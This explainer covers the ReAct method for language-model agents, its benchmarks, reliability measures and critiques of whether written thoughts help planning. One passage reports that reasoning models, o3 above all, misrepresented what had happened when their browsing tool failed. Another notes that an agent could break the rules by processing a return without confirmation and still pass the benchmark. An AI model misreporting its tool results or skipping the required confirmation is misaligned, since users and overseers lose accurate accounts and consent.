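# ReAct: interleaving reasoning and tool calls in language-model agents, and its effect on planning reliability

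## How an agent alternates written reasoning with tool calls

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a method of running a language model as an agent. The model writes a piece of reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it reaches an answer. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022) as a way of writing prompts. AI companies now train their models to work in much the same loop. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, describes it as the pattern behind every modern agent. Researchers still disagree about whether the written reasoning makes agents more reliable at planning, which means choosing and ordering the steps of a task and changing them when a step turns out badly.

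### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the passage and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has produced so far. The context has a maximum length, and the model has no memory apart from its weights and context, so it can't use text that has dropped out of the context.

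A prompt is the part of the context that a person supplies. It can include exemplars, which are worked examples that the model tends to imitate without any change to its weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplars show reasoning before each answer, so the model writes its own intermediate steps too. Each step becomes part of the context, and later predictions can draw on it.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's database. The model can only produce text. In the loop Lambert describes, software called the "harness" sends the context to the model and checks the reply for a request to use a tool. If there is one, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. Otherwise, it passes the reply to the user. The model, its tools and the harness together make up an agent.

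In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers mostly use it to produce reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer or act.

### ReAct's formal definition

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set of possible actions A. It chooses the action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). In a language-model agent, the language model serves as this policy.

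ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, i.e. any text at all. An output that belongs to L is a thought. The difference lies in what each kind of output does to the context:

- An ordinary action runs outside the model and brings something back, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).
- A thought âₜ changes nothing outside and returns no observation, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

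A thought cannot bring in a new fact from the world. Its content comes from the context or the model's weights, and it can improve a plan only by changing the probabilities of what the model outputs next. Yao and colleagues argue that working out the right action from the context often takes a lot of computation. An agent can therefore have every observation it needs and still act wrongly. In one of their household games, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink after observing that the sink held none. Writing that the shaker must be elsewhere would have made the next action much easier to predict.

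The agent in the paper uses thoughts to split a goal into parts and to supply common knowledge (a desk lamp is probably on a desk). It also uses them to pull the relevant fact out of a long observation, note which part of the plan is complete, and change the plan after a failed search.

Because the language space L is unlimited, an agent would have great difficulty learning from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used a pretrained model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, without changing its weights. They gave it one to six exemplars per task, which people wrote by solving the task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. For factual questions, the exemplars had a thought before every action. For games and online shopping, where one attempt could involve dozens of actions, thoughts appeared only occasionally, at points determined by the model's output.

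### One trajectory, step by step

A trajectory is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt at a task. The one below comes from the paper's exemplars for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The agent has three actions. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, *lookup* returns the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase, and *finish* submits an answer. The question mentions a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks who the character's creator named him after.

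| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question comes down to the source of Milhouse's name, so a search for Milhouse should be enough. | search[Milhouse] | Milhouse is a recurring character in the series; Matt Groening created him. |
| 2 | This paragraph does not give the source of the name. The phrase "named after" may lead to it. | lookup[named after] | The name comes from US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
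| 3 | The answer is therefore Richard Nixon. | finish[Richard Nixon] | None; the attempt ends. |

The thought at step 2 is the most useful, because in it the agent recognizes that the search has not answered the question and chooses another way to find the answer. But a person wrote this trajectory, so it shows the behaviour that the researchers hoped to elicit and is not evidence of what the model did.

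The researchers also removed parts of the same exemplar to make prompts for comparison. Removing the thoughts leaves an act-only exemplar, which alternates actions and observations without any written reasoning. Removing the actions and observations leaves a chain-of-thought exemplar, which gives the origin of Milhouse's name (Nixon) without looking it up. All versions end at the right answer, and the act-only one uses the same three actions as the original. The thoughts aren't needed on a question this easy, so any benefit from them would have to appear on tasks where the next action is less obvious.

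### What came before

Before ReAct, reasoning and tool use existed separately. Chain-of-thought prompting (early 2022) was reasoning without actions, so a model that invented a fact in its first step could not check it before building on it. WebGPT (2021) searched and read web pages to answer questions, but as Yao and colleagues point out, it did not model the reasoning explicitly, and it depended on expensive human feedback for its training. In SayCan (2022), a language model proposed actions for a robot, and a second model ranked them by what the robot could do in its surroundings. The system closest to ReAct is Inner Monologue (2022), a robot planner that received feedback from its environment in words. Yao and colleagues credit it as the first such closed loop and say that ReAct builds on it, but they object to the name because the "monologue" mostly restated what was in the environment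 and what remained to be done. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places ReAct in a period when researchers steered unmodified models by prompts. From 2023 researchers increasingly trained models on examples of tool use, and from 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning.

### Three present forms of the loop

A developer can now get thoughts between actions by prompting for them, providing a think tool, or using a model that learned to produce them in training.

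ReAct was originally done through prompting, which does not strictly need examples. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simply instructed the model to write a labelled thought and then an action in a fixed format. Their act-only agent wrote only the action. They compared both with function calling, in which the model requests tools in a format that its developer has built in, so the application does not have to extract the request from ordinary prose.

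A developer can give an agent a think tool, which does nothing except record a thought. The software handles a call to it like any other action, but under ReAct's definition the call is a thought because it changes nothing outside the context. Anthropic promoted the tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose "extended thinking" took place before it began to respond. The think tool gave the model a place to reason after tool results had come in. Its effects varied with the task, and Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking instead in most cases.

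Current reasoning models reason between tool calls without exemplars or a special tool, which is called interleaved thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, describes it as automatic on every model with "adaptive" thinking, a setting that leaves the timing and depth of the reasoning to the model. OpenAI documents the same ability in its reasoning models. Some models with publicly downloadable weights also have it. The *Interleaved Thinking* guide for vLLM, a program that runs such models, lists Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2.

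Two features make the trained form of the loop awkward to study. First, the thoughts are mostly hidden. Anthropic returns a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only its own servers can read, and OpenAI also withholds the raw text. Second, users cannot turn off reasoning in the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests to disable thinking, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set its reasoning effort to "none". An outside researcher therefore cannot turn either model into a clean act-only agent, the control condition in the 2022 experiments.

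Some recent Claude models also write "progress updates" between tool calls, which are short notes on what they have found and what they will do next. These notes are for the person watching the agent. Anthropic distinguishes them from interleaved thinking, even though both arrive in the same kind of block, so text between two tool calls is not always a thought in ReAct's sense.

### How a tool call and its result pass through the context

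Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* works through a small example, a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The application sends the model the question and a description of a tool called get_weather, which takes the name of a city.
2. The model's reply has two blocks. One holds a thought about what the user wants and which tool could supply it. The other names the tool, gives the input "Paris" and carries an identifying code.
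3. The application runs the tool, which returns a temperature of 88°F.
4. The application sends a second request. It contains the original question, the model's whole reply exactly as it arrived (thought included), and a new message with the temperature and the same identifying code.
5. The model continues from this longer context. It can answer, call another tool, or write a further thought before doing either.

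OpenAI describes much the same exchange for its own models. In both cases the observation reaches the model as more text in its context.

Interleaving changes step 5. In a second example from Anthropic, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and a comparison with the monthly average. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons once at the start, calls a calculator (7,500), queries a database (5,200) and answers that the revenue is 44% above average. With interleaved thinking, the model also writes a thought after each tool result. The tool calls and the answer are the same in both versions, so the example shows only where the thoughts go.

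The application has to return the model's thoughts together with tool results, because otherwise the model would resume the task without the reasoning that led to its last action. Anthropic requires the thoughts to be returned unaltered until the model has finished responding to the user's message, however many tool calls that takes. Older Claude models automatically dropped earlier thoughts when the user sent a new message, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes. Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards keep them by default (retained reasoning), and OpenAI made the same switch with GPT-5.6. Retained thoughts take up room in the context, and developers pay for them as input.

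Developers can also omit a model's earlier thoughts by accident. Willison (2025) quotes MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the M2 model, complaining that many applications did not send M2's earlier thoughts back to it. MiniMax considered this omission a cause of poor performance and blamed a widely used OpenAI message format that has no way to return the thoughts. vLLM's sample code avoids the problem by storing the reasoning next to the tool call. Two tests of the same model can therefore differ in how much of its earlier reasoning the model received, and readers may not be able to tell from a published score.

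### How researchers measure reliability

An agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because the model samples its tokens from probabilities and users phrase things differently. An average success rate doesn't show this variation. *τ-bench* proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one that works, but not a customer changing a flight, who depends on a single attempt.

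To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For each task, the ratio is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, it is 15/70, or 0.21. (Simply raising the observed rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, and this shortcut overestimates on average.)

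Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The erratic agent has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The predictable agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest, so its pass^k is 0.80 for any k. The order reverses on pass@4, where the erratic agent scores 0.998 and the predictable one 0.80. Most businesses would prefer the predictable agent, since they can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

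If an agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, its pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ across tasks, which is never lower than the average chance raised to the power k. The gap between the two grows as successes concentrate on particular tasks. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8 of a little under 25%. An agent with the same 61% chance on every task would have scored about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others. An intervention such as adding thoughts could therefore raise pass^k just by making the agent more dependable on easier tasks, which is a reason to look at single-attempt success as well.

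Neither number measures a plan directly. *τ-bench* compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, and checks that the agent gave the user the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the rules by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. An agent can also follow a bad plan and reach the right final state by chance.

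### Four views of the interleaving

Yao, Zhao and colleagues argued in 2022 that interleaving improves planning because thoughts keep the plan up to date while observations keep the thoughts tied to facts. Sceptics hold that the content of the thoughts contributes little, and that the gains come from other parts of the set-up, such as exemplars that closely resemble the task. Advocates of plan-first agents would have the model write a whole plan before its first action and revise it only when something goes wrong. This approach is related to ReWOO, a method that Hu and colleagues describe as separating planning from execution to reduce the overhead of interaction. Others think an agent should reason selectively, because reasoning is worthwhile before some actions and a waste or a hindrance before others.

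## The view that interleaving improves planning and grounding

The case for interleaving has two parts, which Yao and colleagues named "reason to act" and "act to reason". Thoughts help the agent choose its actions, including what to search for next. The actions in turn improve its reasoning by bringing in facts that the model lacks or would otherwise make up. Researchers call this second benefit grounding.

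"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" illustrates interleaving with a person cooking. Once everything is chopped, the cook decides to heat the water. When there is no salt, the cook uses soy sauce instead. The cook opens the fridge to see which dishes are possible and reads a recipe to learn how to prepare dough. The cook reasons about what to do next, then uses what each action reveals to reason further.

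Two predictions follow from the argument. An agent that writes out thoughts should do better than an act-only agent with the same tools, and an agent that can look things up should do better than a model that only reasons. Yao and colleagues tested the first prediction on four tasks and the second on the two that depend on factual knowledge. They used PaLM-540B, which is long superseded, so the relevant results are the differences between prompts rather than the absolute scores.

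### Yao's later account of why reasoning helps

Shunyu Yao, the first author of the ReAct paper, gave a broader explanation of "reason to act" in *The Second Half* (2025). Some years earlier, Yao had trained a language model to play text-based games. It needed millions of training steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to others. People can play a new game reasonably well straight away. Yao attributes the difference to thinking. Before acting, a player can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest may contain one.

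At first glance, letting an agent write thoughts should make it perform worse. Yao calls reasoning "a strange kind of action" because it leaves the world unchanged and there is no limit to what an agent could write. If one of two boxes contains $1 million, choosing at random earns $500,000 on average. Adding n empty boxes lowers the average to $1 million / (n + 2), which approaches zero as n grows. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because no thought completes the task by itself.

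Yao answers that a pretrained model does not choose at random, because it has met the "empty boxes" (thoughts, in this analogy) before in text about all kinds of situations. Choosing some of them prepares it to pick the right box afterwards. The analogy is imperfect, because an agent can still act after writing a thought, whereas a player with only one choice loses by opening an empty box. Reasoning also lets an agent use more computation on some decisions than on others. Yao summarizes the argument as "language generalizes through reasoning in agents".

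Yao offers this as an intuition and apologizes for not fully making sense of it. The essay's evidence is the success of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, whose developers combined pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning. That success fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how much the thoughts between actions contributed.

### Questions that depend on facts

The two knowledge tasks were HotpotQA and Fever. In Fever, the model reads a claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or has too little information to do either. The prompts contained six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for Fever, and adding more did not help. The model saw only the question or claim, so it had to rely on its weights or search. Yao and colleagues gave it a weak search tool, which mostly found pages by their exact names, because they wanted the model to reason about what to look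 up.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" compares ReAct with act-only prompts, chain-of-thought prompts, and a standard prompt that asks for the answer alone. It also tests self-consistency, which samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The last two rows of the table show combinations of methods, described later.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
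|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then majority of 21 | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority of 21 first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat the act-only agent on both tasks, but only by about two points. It scored 4.6 points above chain-of-thought on Fever but 2.0 points below it on HotpotQA, where it also scored below the standard prompt, which involved neither reasoning nor searching. Yao and colleagues explain the Fever result by arguing that true and false claims may differ only slightly, so accurate, up-to-date facts matter a lot.

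The HotpotQA gaps are too small to be strong evidence. *ReAct Prompting*, the researchers' code release page, lists a second run of ReAct with the same model on 500 random questions from each task. That run scored 29.4 on HotpotQA and 62.2 on Fever, against 27.4 and 60.9 in the table. A score near 29% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so a different sample of questions can shift ReAct's score by as much as the gap between ReAct and chain-of-thought.

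Whether ReAct outperforms chain-of-thought has also varied with the model. In *FireAct*, a follow-up that Yao co-wrote, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) prompted two OpenAI models on 500 HotpotQA questions with a Google search tool. GPT-4 scored 45.0 with chain-of-thought and 42.0 with ReAct, while GPT-3.5 scored 28.0 and 31.4. Searching may have added less for GPT-4 because its weights already held more of the answers, but the experiment did not test this.

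### How the two methods failed

Methods with similar scores can make different mistakes. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones from each method. Even among the trajectories with correct answers, 7 of the 50 from chain-of-thought (14%) contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 3 of the 50 from ReAct (6%).

The first two columns of figures below show the share of each method's wrong answers that they assigned to each label. The last two are estimates, made by multiplying each share by the method's overall failure rate on HotpotQA (72.6% for ReAct and 70.6% for chain-of-thought).

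| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct, share of failures | Chain-of-thought, share of failures | ReAct, per 100 questions | Chain-of-thought, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% | 0 | 40 |
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% | 34 | 11 |
| Empty or uninformative search | 23% | n/a | 17 | n/a |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% | 21 | 20 |

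By this estimate, ReAct avoided about 40 hallucination failures per 100 questions, but 23 more reasoning errors and 17 bad searches offset that gain. The exact match is partly luck, since the samples are small and the researchers labelled their own method's output. But the labels help explain how ReAct could remove the main cause of chain-of-thought's failures and still score slightly lower.

The paper's best evidence for grounding is also evidence against a simple version of the planning claim. Yao and colleagues concede that alternating thoughts, actions and observations made the model's reasoning less flexible. One frequent error was a loop in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. They suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The model also had difficulty recovering and forming a new line of thought after an uninformative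 search.

One Fever trajectory shows how an agent can depend too heavily on its observations. The claim was that Soyuz, the Soviet spacecraft, was part of the American space program. The agent searched for Soyuz and found no mention of the American program, then searched for the American program and found no mention of Soyuz. It answered that there was not enough information, but the correct label was "refutes". Its last thought ended "I am not sure if this claim is true or not", the same words that end a thought in one of the three exemplars. The model may have copied the exemplar's expression of uncertainty as well as its format.

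The scores can also understate the value of looking things up. One HotpotQA question asked about the size of a hotel that had since grown, so the labeled answer was out of date. Only the ReAct agent found the current figure. The act-only agent had the same access to the web but failed because it did not reason about how to use it.

### Switching between searching and reasoning

Since the two methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them with two rules:

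- **ReAct first.** If the agent has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever, discard the attempt and take the majority answer from the sampled chains of thought. Little is lost by stopping there. Of the trajectories that reached a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA took seven steps, and 1.33% on Fever took five.
- **Chain-of-thought first.** Sample n chains of thought. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, run ReAct instead. With 21 samples, this means ten votes or fewer. The disagreement suggests that the model's own knowledge does not settle the question.

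The ReAct-first rule scored highest on HotpotQA (35.1), and the chain-of-thought-first rule scored highest on Fever (64.6). Both rules needed only three to five sampled chains to match a majority vote over 21 chains.

Much of the HotpotQA gain came from voting. Taking the majority of 21 chain-of-thought answers raised the score from 29.4 to 33.4 without any searches, and adding ReAct raised it another 1.7 points. On Fever, adding ReAct raised the voting score by 4.2 points. Yao and colleagues did not test voting with ReAct alone, so it is unclear how a majority of 21 ReAct attempts would have compared. The Fever result suggests that searching helps most when the model's own answers disagree.

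### Fine-tuning smaller models

ReAct prompting suited only the largest version of PaLM. With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions, it did worse on HotpotQA than standard, chain-of-thought or act-only prompting. Yao and colleagues thought that small models had difficulty learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

They then fine-tuned the small models, continuing their training on a narrower set of examples. To avoid writing thousands of trajectories by hand, they had PaLM-540B answer questions with ReAct and kept 3,000 trajectories that ended in the right answer. They prepared data for the other three methods in the same way. After fine-tuning, ReAct performed best of the four. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompting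 method on PaLM-540B.

Fine-tuned act-only models also did much better than fine-tuned standard and chain-of-thought models, so a large part of the advantage came from learning to search. Yao and colleagues argue that the standard and chain-of-thought data taught models to memorize facts, some of them false, whereas the act-only and ReAct data taught them how to find facts. With further training, the standard and chain-of-thought models soon got worse, while the act-only and ReAct models generally kept improving. This is further evidence for the benefit of grounding. The thoughts also helped, but did not account for most of the difference.

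Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with other models and 500 trajectories from GPT-4. Fine-tuning raised the HotpotQA score of the small open model Llama-2-7B from 14.8 to 26.2, and that of GPT-3.5 from 31.4 to 39.2. They also made the search tool return "None" half the time, at random. GPT-3.5 with a ReAct prompt fell from 31.4 to 20.8, while the fine-tuned version fell from 39.2 to 33.6. When the tool returned random search results instead of "None", the fine-tuned version lost two points and the prompted version lost nearly nine. An agent's ability to cope with a bad observation therefore depended on its training as well as on the ReAct loop. Later training methods go well beyond copying successful trajectories.

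### Grounding in newer agents

Looking things up still reduces factual errors in models that reason far better than PaLM did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which another model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that 3.7% of claims were wrong when gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, wrote short biographies without web access. With web access, the rate was 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The model could reason in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of browsing but doesn't show whether reasoning between searches helped. Without web access, the same model also gave wrong answers to 40% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, so it still needed outside facts despite its good reasoning.

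Access to a tool does not ground a model's reply if the tool returns nothing useful. OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and measured how often the model's reply misrepresented what had happened. The rate was 61% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that it could not complete a task.

Agents that retrieve evidence as they work can still make claims that it doesn't support. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six "deep research" agents, which plan, search and summarize repeatedly before writing a report. Between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims either had no support in the retrieved sources or cited a source that did not support them. Outright fabrication made up 10 to 15 percentage points of this. These rates are far above what an ordinary user would see,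 because the researchers chose 75 of their 100 queries for the hallucinations they had caused in two other agents, and made the other 25 unanswerable. The rates also aren't comparable with the 0% in the 2022 paper, which counted the causes of wrong short answers rather than checking individual claims.

A search can also find the right page without finding the needed fact. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) studied a system in which GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, broke each question into sub-questions and searched for each in turn. They checked 6,401 of these steps on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four facts. The search missed the relevant passage in 30.7% of steps. In another 27.3%, it found the passage, but GPT-4.1-mini, also used as the judge, rated the text as lacking the needed fact. Standard measures of search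 quality would count these steps as successes. The model was a somewhat stricter judge than human readers, so the 27.3% figure may be a little high. Switching to a different type of search engine did not reduce such failures. When both engines found the right passage, 77% of the failures recurred.

Too many observations can reduce accuracy, although "act to reason" assumes that observations help. *TAEC* (2026) compares ReAct with a single search on questions about documents, where the search returns images of pages. ReAct scored lower in four of the comparisons. On questions where ReAct stopped after one search, it scored within a few points of the single-search method and often above it. The large losses came on questions where it searched again. ReAct's context reached 93 images per question, and accuracy fell as the number of images rose, even when the page with the answer was already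 among them.

On a task closer to Fever, ReAct has kept its lead over chain-of-thought. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compares the two on 50 claims about data in tables. With the open model Qwen3-32B, ReAct scored 78% and chain-of-thought 70%, a difference of four claims. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the scores were 60% and 54%. ReAct did well on claims that needed several numerical checks, and after a failed tool call the agent could return to the table and try another approach. With chain-of-thought, the models sometimes misread whether a higher number was better. But when Qwen3-8B got a claim right with chain-of-thought and wrong with ReAct, the cause was always an error in running a tool, which matches the 2022 pattern of bad observations.

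### Planning in games and online shopping

The evidence for "reason to act" comes mainly from the other two tasks. ALFWorld is a text-based game in a simulated household, where the agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1". Its six types of task are moving an object, moving it after cleaning, heating or cooling it, examining it under a lamp, and moving two objects. A game may have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps to finish.

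Yao and colleagues wrote three exemplars for each type of task. One is about putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. Its first thought splits the task into finding, taking, cleaning and placing the lettuce. The second lists the places where a lettuce is likely to be and decides to check them one by one, starting with the fridge. Later thoughts record that a step is complete and name the next one. By using two of the three exemplars at a time, in either order, the researchers made six prompts for each type of task. They then deleted the thoughts to make matching act-only prompts. (The act-only lettuce exemplar printed in the paper still has one thought in it, probably by mistake. If the slip had any effect, it would have helped the act-only agent.)

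On 134 games that were not in the prompts, the agent succeeded 71% of the time with the best set of ReAct prompts and 45% with the best act-only set. The six sets of ReAct prompts averaged 57%, and the worst, at 48%, still beat the best act-only set. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories per task type, reached 37% in the best of eight runs.

The comparison of best prompts somewhat overstates the typical benefit. Across the six matched pairs, ReAct's relative gain over act-only ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%. Since ReAct averaged 57%, this implies an act-only average of roughly 35%, so the thoughts added about 22 percentage points in a typical pair, compared with 26 between the best prompts. This typical gain is still by far the largest effect of thoughts in the paper.

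ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% depending on which two exemplars the model saw and their order. That 23-point difference is about as large as the gain from adding thoughts, which is a problem for a claim about reliability. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, and it did beat act-only every time.

The gains were also uneven. With the best prompts, thoughts added 16 to 22 points on the cleaning, heating and cooling tasks, which have an extra step in the middle. They added 4 points on moving a single object and 6 on examining one under a lamp. They added nothing on moving two objects, where keeping track of progress should matter most, and both agents succeeded 41% of the time. The breakdown is rough because there were only about 22 games per type, but it better fits the idea that thoughts helped the agent divide up a goal than the idea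 that they helped it keep its place in a long task.

The researchers tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered by rewriting the exemplars in the style of Inner Monologue, so that the thoughts stated only the goal and the current step. In the lettuce exemplar, the agent wrote "First I need to find a lettuce" before several moves in a row, without guessing where a lettuce might be. The best of these prompts succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 71% for ReAct. Agents using them often misjudged when a step was complete or could not work out where to look.

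In average scores, the gap between ReAct and the version with rewritten thoughts shrinks to nine points (57% against 48%). The act-only average is an estimated 35%, so simply restating the goal may have produced more than half of the total gain. The rewritten thoughts did better than ReAct's on cleaning tasks, averaging 59% against 39%. They also appeared much more often, so the experiment changed the frequency of the thoughts as well as their content.

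A smaller demonstration tests more directly whether thoughts steer actions. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed after writing a thought that contained a false statement. When a person deleted that statement and added a hint to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Changing the text of a thought could therefore change what the agent did. But the hint added information from a person, and the original failure shows that a wrong thought could also mislead the agent.

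WebShop, the fourth task, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and has to buy something that fits. With one example in the prompt, ReAct met every requirement on 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for act-only. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier trained agents met every requirement on about 29% of requests, and expert humans on 59.6%. The average share of requirements met rose less, from 62.3% with act-only to 66.6% with ReAct, which suggests that thoughts often helped with the last detail or two.

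It is debatable how much of this is planning. The thoughts in the WebShop exemplar compare products and options with the request, for instance noting that the "bright citrus" and "3 ounce" options fit a request for deodorant. This is careful reading of an observation, and Yao and colleagues attribute ReAct's gain to this kind of matching. The experts' advantage was closer to planning, since they explored many more products and rewrote their searches more often.

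None of the 2022 experiments included an agent that wrote a full plan first and then carried it out. The ALFWorld and WebShop results therefore show that agents did better with some written reasoning than with none, but not whether the reasoning had to come between the actions. The ALFWorld agents also used greedy decoding, which gives the same output for the same context, so the experiments could not show whether an agent would succeed repeatedly when its sampling or its user's wording varied. It is also disputed whether the thoughts caused the gain, because researchers who later varied the ALFWorld prompts traced much of the performance to the examples in the prompts.

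## The view that the written thoughts are not what helps

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) argue in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* that ReAct agents succeed because the solved examples in their prompts closely resemble the task. They think the model mostly copies an example and fills in new objects, which they call approximate retrieval, and that the written thoughts add little. If they are right, a ReAct agent will do badly on any kind of task for which nobody has written an example, however sensible its thoughts look.

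The three researchers, at Arizona State University, reran ALFWorld and WebShop with altered prompts between April and September 2024. They mainly tested two versions of GPT-3.5, two of GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), an earlier preprint, has no act-only agent and no WebShop results. It also reports a lower ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct (44.7% instead of 50.7%), which makes the altered prompts look better by comparison.

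### Three changes to the prompts

Bhambri and colleagues edited only the two exemplars in each ALFWorld prompt. In ReAct, these exemplars are always games of the same type as the new one. The models copied the exemplars' format closely, so an agent wrote thoughts only if its exemplars had them.

Bhambri and colleagues first changed where the thoughts appear. In one exemplar, an agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. It writes one thought about where apples are likely to be and another when it has found one. The researchers merged all these thoughts into one, placed before the first action. Since the agent could not yet know where the apple was, they made the later parts conditional: "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it." A second version also replaced the names of items and places with "the object" and "the desired location".

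They then changed the content in four ways:

- The placebo replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- The reordered version reversed the sentences within each thought, so that the agent wrote that it must take the apple before writing that it had found one.
- The failure version added two invalid actions, such as putting down an apple that the agent was not holding, and the game's reply, "Nothing happens."
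- The explained-failure version added a thought after each invalid action, giving the reason (the agent does not have the apple).

Finally, they changed the exemplars themselves. They swapped in synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", and replaced one or both exemplars with games of another type. An agent that had to heat some food might see two exemplars about simply moving an object.

### What happened when the thoughts changed

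The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld games that each agent completed. The GPT-4 column is for the newer version, from June 2023.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts (act-only) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| All at the start, names removed | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
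| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failure | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Explained failure | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 46.6%. The older GPT-4, which has no score for acting without thoughts (act-only), rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. The newer GPT-4 did far better with act-only, scoring 70.0% compared with 26.7% for ReAct. Claude 3 Opus did better with ReAct, scoring 56.6% compared with 43.3% for act-only.

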